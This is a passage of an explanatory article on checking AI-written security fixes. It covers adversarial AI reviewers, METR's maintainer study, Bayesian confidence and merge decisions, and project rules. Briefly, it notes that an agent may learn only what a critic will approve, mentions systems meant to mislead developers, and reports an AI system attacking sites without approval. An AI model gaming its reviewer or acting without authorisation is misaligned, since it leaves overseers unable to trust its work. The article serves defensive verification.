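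In Song's experiment, a review in a new session scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than one in the session that had produced the work, and the difference could be due to chance. An earlier pilot by Song gives more reason for caution, because later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. Starting a new session is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it can't remove a blind spot that comes from the model's training.

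Anthropic also recommends telling the reviewer to assume that the report is wrong and to look for reasons. A reviewer checking a fix could similarly assume that the bug is still there and look for an input that triggers it. In Anthropic's experience, adding such a reviewer roughly halved the share of reported bugs that nobody could exploit, and requiring the reviewer to build a working proof of concept brought false alarms close to zero. However, Anthropic sells the model, and these results concern bug reports rather than fixes.

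Without that second requirement, a hostile reviewer may invent problems. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more often. *From Discussion to Execution* (2026) tested open-source models on data-science code and found them worse at reviewing code than text, especially code that had already been patched.

The reviewer should have to run the code as well as read it. If a reviewer only reports that the arithmetic in the faulty check `off + len > 16` looks unsafe, a developer who doesn't know about integer wrapping can't tell whether the objection is serious. But if the reviewer has to supply an input that still overflows the buffer, the developer can check the objection by running that input, without trusting the reviewer.

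If one reviewer demonstrates that a fix fails, that should outweigh any number of approvals. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, less than the 90.5 per cent that the best model scored alone. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Someone who doesn't know the law can't easily tell which model to believe, but a developer can often check a reviewer's objection to a fix by running the input that is said to fail.

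A failed attack on a patch is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The reviewer may have given up too early, or may share the misconception that led to the wrong fix. Anthropic's guide recommends having a fresh agent attack each patch after the usual tests, with a person still taking responsibility for the result.

AI safety researchers study the same problem under the name scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise work they couldn't do themselves. In one approach, a model writes a critique for a person to check. In another, called debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. Suppose one model claims that the ECCSI fix in wolfSSL is complete, and another claims that some value besides zero still allows forgery. A developer who doesn't know the mathematics can't judge the argument, and may find a confident wrong answer more convincing than a right one.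 But if the second model produces a forged signature that the patched library accepts, the developer knows the fix has failed.

Developers can also ask several models for a fix and choose one of the results. Choosing the most popular answer is risky, because it may be a shared mistake. Zietsman cites a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, who found that voting tends to discard correct solutions that only a minority of models produce. A selection method that favoured variety recovered up to 95 per cent of the gain that fully independent models would have offered. A simple alternative is to compare the fixes through differential testing, though this won't reveal a mistake they all share.

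### Google's AI reviewers for Chrome

Google uses several of these steps on its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how one agent writes several candidate fixes for a bug and a second, called the critic, chooses the best. The two then work in a loop that imitates ordinary code review. Other agents write tests and check that they work on all the systems Chrome supports. Finally, a developer reviews the fix.

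Chrome versions 149 and 150 included fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI models now propose fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, so they probably contributed to many of these, but Google doesn't say how many. It also doesn't say how many fixes later proved incomplete, broke something else or had to be withdrawn. AppSec Santa, a security newsletter, pointed out this omission and found no company that had published a withdrawal rate for AI-written security fixes.

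Google doesn't say how often the critic rejects a fix, or how often the developer finds a mistake the critic missed, so we can't judge how much the critic contributes. The critic's approval may also be less informative because the agent can revise its fix until the critic approves it. The agent may learn only what the critic will approve, just as an agent that sees the proof of concept may learn only to stop that one failure. A second critic that took no part in the revisions would give the developer a fairer test of the fix.

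The pipeline also depends on knowledge that many projects don't have. Google's developers wrote files for the AI models that list which parts of Chrome must not trust each other. Google also gave its bug-finding agents a record of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and Chrome's full code history. The final reviewer works on Chrome and has the project's experts as colleagues. A developer who used the same arrangement on unfamiliar cryptographic code would have as many AI reviewers but much less expertise to support them.

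### What maintainers catch after the tests pass

The best measurement of what human experts add comes from a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do. METR asked four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The changes were attempts to resolve ordinary issues from the projects' past, not security bugs in particular. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

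METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a perfect score, so an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would count as half. The unadjusted acceptance rate for AI-written changes that passed the tests was only about a third to a half.

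Not all the rejected changes were wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The change did not resolve the issue, or it had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The top two matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a bug is gone. Poor code may still work well, but it will make later changes harder and riskier.

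The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without resolving the issue. Many more of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in that area. If this trend has continued, a larger share of today's rejections may concern style. The newest agents in the study date from 2025, so its overall rejection rate is weak evidence about current agents.

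The conditions differed from normal work in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Each agent had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

The 68 per cent figure also matters to a developer who relies on one expert, because these maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, even though they rated the typical change about 90 per cent ready. An expert's rejection is therefore much more useful with a reason, and most useful when the reason is an input that the fix handles wrongly.

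### Asking an expert the right question

Experts can't review every AI-written fix. By March, Chrome's security team had received more bug reports in 2026 than in all of 2025. Sorting one report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. At half an hour each, the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November would take more than 2,500 hours to sort, over a year of full-time work for one person. Judging the fixes would take more time, and few people know enough about elliptic curves or kernel memory management to do it. Many of them already maintain software that receives these reports.

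A developer who gets half an hour of an expert's time shouldn't spend it on "Does this look right?". The expert would have to work out what the code does, what the AI changed and which parts are in doubt, and might then check only the parts that are easy to check. It is better to arrive with the proof of concept, the fix, the results of any tests and one or two specific questions. For the buffer example, these might be:

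- "Should the function accept a copy that exactly fills the buffer?"
- "Which values of `off` and `len` would you try first if you wanted to break this check?"
- "The fix assumes that every caller passes unsigned numbers. Is that always true?"

The developer can turn the answers to the first two questions into tests and run them again after any later change. The third gives the expert one assumption to examine instead of a whole program.

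The order in which the expert sees the material matters too. The Debian maintainer passed on a mistaken description. The developer can avoid this by showing the expert the code and the proof of concept and asking what is causing the failure before revealing the AI's diagnosis. If the expert's diagnosis matches the AI's, that is better evidence than if the expert had read the AI's version first and approved it.

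An AI model can also help prepare the conversation. Anthropic's guide suggests having one draft a description of who might attack the system and which inputs it can trust, based on the code, documentation and past bugs. Someone who knows the system then corrects the draft, which is much faster than writing one from scratch. The guide quotes a security chief who found that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

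Once an expert has stated a rule, the developer can write it beside the code, where later reviewers will see it. Zietsman discovered by accident how much this can help. In one of his experiments, the code comments at first stated the specialist rules that the planted bugs broke, so Claude could check the code against them. After he removed the rules, Claude missed one of the five bugs in every review. That bug was in a function for estimating interest rates between two known dates, and finding it required only one fact about how bond markets do the calculation.

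## How should a developer decide whether to merge the fix?

Tests, proofs and reviews rarely settle whether a fix is right, so the developer usually has to merge it, reject it or wait without being certain. The choice depends on how likely the fix is to be right and how much harm each option could do. Rough estimates of both are often enough to decide, and sometimes the developer can see from them that another week of testing couldn't change the decision.

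### How much does a passing test prove?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. For a fix that passes a test, it is:

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(pass)

P(correct), the prior, is the chance before the test that the fix is correct, and P(correct | pass) is the chance after it has passed.

Suppose half of an AI agent's fixes are correct. Of all its fixes, 97 per cent stop the PoC, and 78 per cent also stop every other crashing input that a fuzzer has found for the same bug. These rates are close to those of the three best agents on PatchBench, the set of hard C and C++ vulnerabilities described earlier, although those agents fixed slightly more than half of the bugs correctly. If correct fixes always pass, a thousand fixes divide like this:

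| Test | Correct fixes that pass | Wrong fixes that pass | Chance that a passing fix is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The PoC | 500 | 470 | 52% |
| The PoC and the other crashing inputs | 500 | 280 | 64% |

Passing the PoC hardly raises the probability that the fix is correct, because 470 of the 500 wrong fixes pass it too. With the exact figures for Codex, the best agent, the probability starts at 59 per cent and rises to 61 and then 72 per cent.

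The developer may learn even less from running the PoC again. If the agent has already run it and discarded the fixes that failed, the developer receives a fix with a 52 per cent chance of being correct, and another run only confirms that the agent reported the result accurately.

The calculation assumes that correct fixes always pass. In the Northwestern experiments, correct fixes almost always passed the PoC, but they are less likely to pass a test suite in which some tests fail at random.

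It also assumes that the benchmark resembles the developer's own case. Every PatchBench bug crashes the program, so the figures don't apply to a missing permission check or a reused nonce. Shen and colleagues also ran every model at medium reasoning effort and turned off web search. An agent with more freedom, or an easier bug, should start with a higher prior. The next table keeps the pass rates for wrong fixes the same and changes only the prior:

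| Before testing | After the PoC | After the other crashing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 43% |
| 50% | 52% | 64% |
| 70% | 71% | 81% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% |

The prior matters more than either test. A prior of 90 per cent might be reasonable for the NSS array limit, which a developer can check by counting. A developer who doesn't know the mathematics behind the ECCSI signature flaw has no good reason to go above 50 per cent. Nobody can choose the prior exactly, so a developer can try a low value and a high one to see whether the decision changes.

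All these rates describe honest mistakes, and they would not hold for a system that meant to mislead the developer.

### When several checks count as one

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly with odds than with probabilities. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. Each time a fix passes a check, the developer multiplies the odds by the chance that a correct fix passes, divided by the chance that a wrong one does. In the example, every correct fix passes on all the crashing inputs, and so do 280 of the 500 wrong ones (56 per cent). The multiplier is therefore 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.79, which raises the odds to 1.79 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent.

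Fuzzing the fix again adds less evidence than the first run did, because the same fuzzer starts from the same PoC and tries much the same inputs. Suppose the fix survives runs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Multiplying the odds by 1.79 three times would give 5.7 to 1, or 85 per cent, but a wrong fix that survived on Monday will probably survive on Tuesday too. If the later runs only repeat the first, the probability is still 64 per cent.

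The two PatchBench checks also overlap, because the set of crashing inputs includes the original PoC. Of the 470 wrong fixes that passed the first check, 280 (60 per cent) also pass the second, compared with 56 per cent of all wrong fixes. To combine the checks correctly, the developer needs to use the 60 per cent figure.

The same caution applies to a reviewer's approval. The reviewer in the previous section's example misses 30 per cent of wrong fixes and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, so approval multiplies the odds that a fix is correct by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. That would raise the probability from 64 per cent to 84. But the wrong fixes that survive fuzzing may also be the hardest to spot by reading. If the reviewer misses 60 per cent of those, approval raises the probability only to 73 per cent.

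Adding a different kind of check can help more than repeating the same one. On PatchBench, 174 of Codex's fixes stopped every crashing input, and 126 of those (72 per cent) passed all the other checks too. The same 126 were among the 151 fixes that preserved the program's proper behaviour, making up 83 per cent of them. For this agent, preserved behaviour was therefore better evidence of a correct fix than the absence of crashes. A developer who has no correct fix to compare against can partly check whether behaviour is preserved by comparing the new code with the old and running the project's tests.

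About 7 per cent of the Codex fixes that passed every check were still incomplete, so a developer who relies on similar tests shouldn't claim much more than 93 per cent confidence in a fix for this kind of bug.

### How sure does the developer need to be?

The decision depends on how much harm, *W*, a wrong fix would do. Let *p* be the probability that the fix is correct. If a correct fix does no harm, the expected harm of merging (the average over many similar decisions) is (1 − *p*) × *W*.

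The developer can also leave the bug open until an expert is free, or use a temporary measure such as switching off the faulty feature. Let *A* be the harm of whichever alternative is less bad. Merging is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *A*, which means:

*p* > 1 − *A*/*W*

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the developer can measure them in money, hours or anything else that suits both.

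For example, an internal tool might plan a company's weekly staff rota and crash on spreadsheets with an empty column. An expert can look at it in three weeks. Without a fix, someone would have to correct the spreadsheets by hand until then, which would take about 6 hours in total, compared with 9 hours to plan the rotas without the tool. If the AI's fix is wrong, the staff might spend 10 hours noticing the mistake, restoring the old version and repairing a rota. Merging is therefore worthwhile if the fix has more than a 40 per cent chance of being right. A fix that has passed only the PoC has a 52 per cent chance, so it is worth merging.

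A company that makes a network device faces a harder choice. When a customer sets up the device, it generates a secret key from random bytes:

```c
unsigned char key[32];
read_random(key, 32);
```

The function `read_random` returns the number of bytes it has delivered. Just after the device is switched on, it may deliver only four, and the program ignores the shortfall. The other 28 bytes of the key are then whatever happened to be in memory. A sanitizer reports that the program uses memory before storing anything in it. An AI proposes this fix:

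```c
unsigned char key[32] = {0};     /* "= {0}" added */
read_random(key, 32);
```

The new code fills the key with zeros before reading random bytes into it. The sanitizer report disappears, the regression suite passes and the device works. But when only four random bytes arrive, the other 28 are always zero, so an attacker has to try at most 2³² keys (about 4.3 billion). Trying them all at a million per second takes about 72 minutes. A better fix would check the value that `read_random` returns and make a key only if all 32 bytes arrived.

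Suppose the company must wait two weeks for a cryptographer, and 400 customers set up a device in that time. The company can't tell which keys are weak, so every affected customer will need half an hour to replace theirs. As a temporary measure, customers could each spend 15 minutes loading a key made on another computer. If the company merges a wrong fix, it may not notice for a year, by which time 10,000 customers will need new keys.

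| | Rota tool | Key generation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a wrong fix | 10 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Leave the bug open until an expert is free | 6 hours | 200 hours |
| Use a temporary measure | 9 hours | 100 hours |
| Probability needed to merge | 40% | 98% |

These figures are invented, and those for the device leave out anything an attacker might steal, but they still show why the company should wait. Even at 93 per cent confidence, merging would have an expected harm of 350 hours, compared with 100 for the temporary measure. Merging would still be worse if a wrong fix did only a third as much harm. No amount of extra fuzzing could justify merging, so the developer should spend the time finding a cryptographer.

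### A hidden bug can be worse than an open one

In the key-generation example, a wrong fix costs 25 times as much as leaving the bug open because the problem lasts longer, although the keys are equally weak in both cases. While the bug is open, the company knows it has to act. Once it merges the wrong fix, it closes the report, drops the temporary measure and tells customers the problem is over. The fix also silences the sanitizer, the only tool that was reporting a problem.

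A published fix can also attract attackers. In November 2026, Google's researchers found an AI system on an exposed server that compared website software before and after each security fix to work out what had changed, then attacked sites that still ran the old version. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, nobody had to approve the attacks. An incomplete fix could be more dangerous, because it also points attackers to the flaw but leaves users exposed even if they install it promptly. The attackers in Stone's cases returned to flaws that developers had only partly fixed.

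An incomplete fix can still be useful if attackers are already using the exact method it blocks. The developer can merge it as a temporary measure, but keep the bug report open and tell users that a fuller fix will follow, since much of the harm of false assurance comes from treating the bug as closed.

### What does waiting cost?

The harm of leaving a bug unfixed depends on who can reach it. Tuskira, the security firm that analysed Mythos Preview's findings, suggests that companies ask whether the faulty code runs in their systems, who can reach it, whether anyone is attacking it, and whether an existing defence already blocks the attack. Help Net Security reports Tuskira's example of a critical flaw in the web server nginx. In Tuskira's illustrative numbers, a company might run 1,200 copies, but only three might be open to the public, have the vulnerable settings and lack a protective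 filter. Those three need emergency action, and the rest can wait for ordinary testing. Tuskira wrote the questions for companies that install other people's fixes, but they work equally well for a developer's own code.

Waiting to merge a fix is becoming riskier, because when one AI model finds a bug, others may find it too. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Google's Project Zero will cut the usual 90 days before disclosure to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving to 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 for the rest, and says different people increasingly find the same bugs. Both organisations have evidence from their own reports, but the deadlines are a judgement. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the pressure will make maintainers burn out and give up.

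A deadline is a reason to put a temporary measure in place early, but it doesn't make a doubtful fix more likely to be right.

### Making mistakes cheaper

The developer can also lower *W*, the harm of a wrong fix. This sometimes takes less effort than raising the probability that the fix is right.

The developer should prefer the smallest change that fixes the root cause, even if that change is in a different file from the crash. A small fix gives a reviewer less to check, and the developer can undo it without losing other work. OpenAI tells users of its Codex Security tool to ask for the smallest safe change. The fix must still address the root cause, because the smallest change is often an extra check at the place where the program crashes, which was the most common kind of wrong fix on PatchBench.

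A staged release gives the new version to a few users first. Suppose the fix breaks the program for one user in a thousand. With 1,000 users in the first stage, the chance that at least one of them has the problem is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is above 99 per cent. Someone still has to notice the problem and report it. Staging would do little to reveal a flaw in the key-generation fix, because the devices would still work normally for everyone.

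With open-source software, staging also gives attackers time to study the fix before most users have it. Google calls this delay the patch gap. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes Google as saying that fixes typically take weeks to reach Chrome's main release. For an urgent vulnerability, the developer may have to shorten the stages and accept a greater risk of breaking something. A company fixing its own private web service can stage the release more safely because outsiders can't read the change.

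Monitoring works best when the developer decides in advance what a wrong fix would look like. In the buffer example, the program could record `off` and `len` every time the new check rejects a copy. If the AI had written `>=` by mistake, everyday use would soon produce records of rejected copies with `off` = 0 and `len` = 16, which should succeed. The developer would not catch the faulty check `off + len > 16` this way, because it allows a copy that it should reject.

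Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) describes the company's use of rollback, which means returning to the previous version, for AI-written patches on its own systems. AI agents patch software around the clock under human review, and when a patch makes a service perform worse, Google's systems detect this and reverse the patch automatically. Google doesn't say how often this happens or how many wrong patches escape detection. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks* says it also remains unclear how reliable patches from the version Google sells are in live use.

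Rolling back the fix restores the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code has done. The rota tool's owner can restore last week's rota from a backup, but the device maker can't recall 10,000 keys by reinstalling an old version. Rolling back also brings back the original bug, so the developer should keep the temporary measure ready.

Finally, the developer can use the AI's diagnosis and have an expert write the fix, as Valsorda did with his own code. The AI does the searching, which can take an expert days, and the expert decides what the code should do. This would suit the key-generation bug well, because the AI correctly identified where the program used unfilled memory. A cryptographer who saw those two lines would probably ask at once why the program ignores the number of bytes delivered. This approach still uses scarce expert time, so it makes most sense where a wrong fix would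 do serious harm and be hard to reverse.

### What do projects require?

Most published rules on AI-written fixes combine tests with a responsible human. The evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation group, tells developers never to trust AI patches blindly and to require both automated tests and review by another person before merging (OpenSSF, 2026). Its guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, announced on 20 October 2026, makes verifying a fix a separate step from writing it. Wheeler warns that the guide's advice on verification improves the chances of success but doesn't guarantee it.

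The guide bases its warning about AI fixes on measurements, including PatchBench and the disputed 1Password study. It also reports that Trail of Bits, the study's main critic, found that 86 per cent of 3,067 fixes from the study blocked the supplied proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit. Trail of Bits said that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. These results are good reason to require tests beyond the PoC.

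The evidence for human review is more mixed. METR's maintainers caught many problems that the tests had missed, but participants in the code-review experiments overlooked many flaws even after a warning. None of this research measured whether projects that require review merge fewer wrong fixes. The rule also requires a peer reviewer, who may lack the same specialist knowledge that the developer lacks.

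OpenSSF advises developers to turn each fixed vulnerability into a lasting test or fuzzing setup. A test that runs after every change can catch one that undoes the fix, as happened with the patch for PetitPotam.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a human may sign, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The rule came out of a discussion at the kernel maintainers' 2025 summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), and first appeared with Linux 7.0. It is based on the maintainers' agreement, not on measurements. A signature shows who is responsible for a mistake, but not whether that person understood the fix.

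The maintainers have changed their minds about labelling AI's contribution. At first, contributors had to name the model they had used. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) replaced the name with the word "LLM" in *coding-assistants*, arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The copy of the rules published in early November doesn't ask for a label at all. The name was of some use for estimating how likely a fix was to be correct before reviewing it, since agents on PatchBench correctly fixed between 30 and 59 per cent of the bugs, depending on the agent.

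The kernel's rules also require an AI assistant to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, build it, and then either rerun the reproducer or repeat the whole analysis. These last checks are weak, because most wrong fixes on PatchBench passed the reproducer, and a model that repeats its own analysis may repeat its own mistake. The rules also advise writing the fix in the session where the model found the bug, because its reasoning is still available there, but they cite no evidence for this. A developer can follow both this advice and OpenSSF's advice to confirm findings in a separate step by writing the fix in one session and checking it in another.

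Google also restricts which AI-generated fixes it sends for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz. Kilian and Ingram say that Google checks each project's guidelines and sends nothing if they restrict AI-written code. Other projects can opt out. The service covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, where a sanitizer can at least confirm that the crash is gone. Google promises to send a patch only when it has "high confidence" in it, but hasn't published how many of its patches are correct.

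CodeMender, the agent that writes those fixes, is also available to businesses. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), the agent asks an AI model to judge whether each patch breaks anything else, and a person must approve every change before it enters the project's code. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that in November Google added human checks before the agent runs commands or writes files. Those checks control the agent's testing but don't show whether a patch is correct. CodeMender was still in preview at the time.

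ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google’s Project Fortify* also recommends a test that fails on the version in use and passes on the proposed fix. It warns that this test isn't enough, since a patch could pass it and still block legitimate requests, replacing a security problem with a broken service. This advice follows from logic and doesn't need an experiment to support it.

One of the kernel's rules is especially useful to a developer with incomplete evidence. If nobody could build or test a fix, or reproduce the bug, the contributor must say so explicitly. The developer who merges the buffer fix could follow the same principle in the message that accompanies the change:

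```
Fix buffer overflow in store()

An AI tool found the bug and wrote the fix.
Tested: the original PoC; every pair of off and len from 0 to 20;
        ten minutes of fuzzing from the PoC.
Not tested: processors with 16-bit integers.
Not checked: whether any caller can pass a negative number.
```

A reviewer with only half an hour can start with the last two lines. If the program later fails on a small processor, the next developer will know that nobody tested the fix there.
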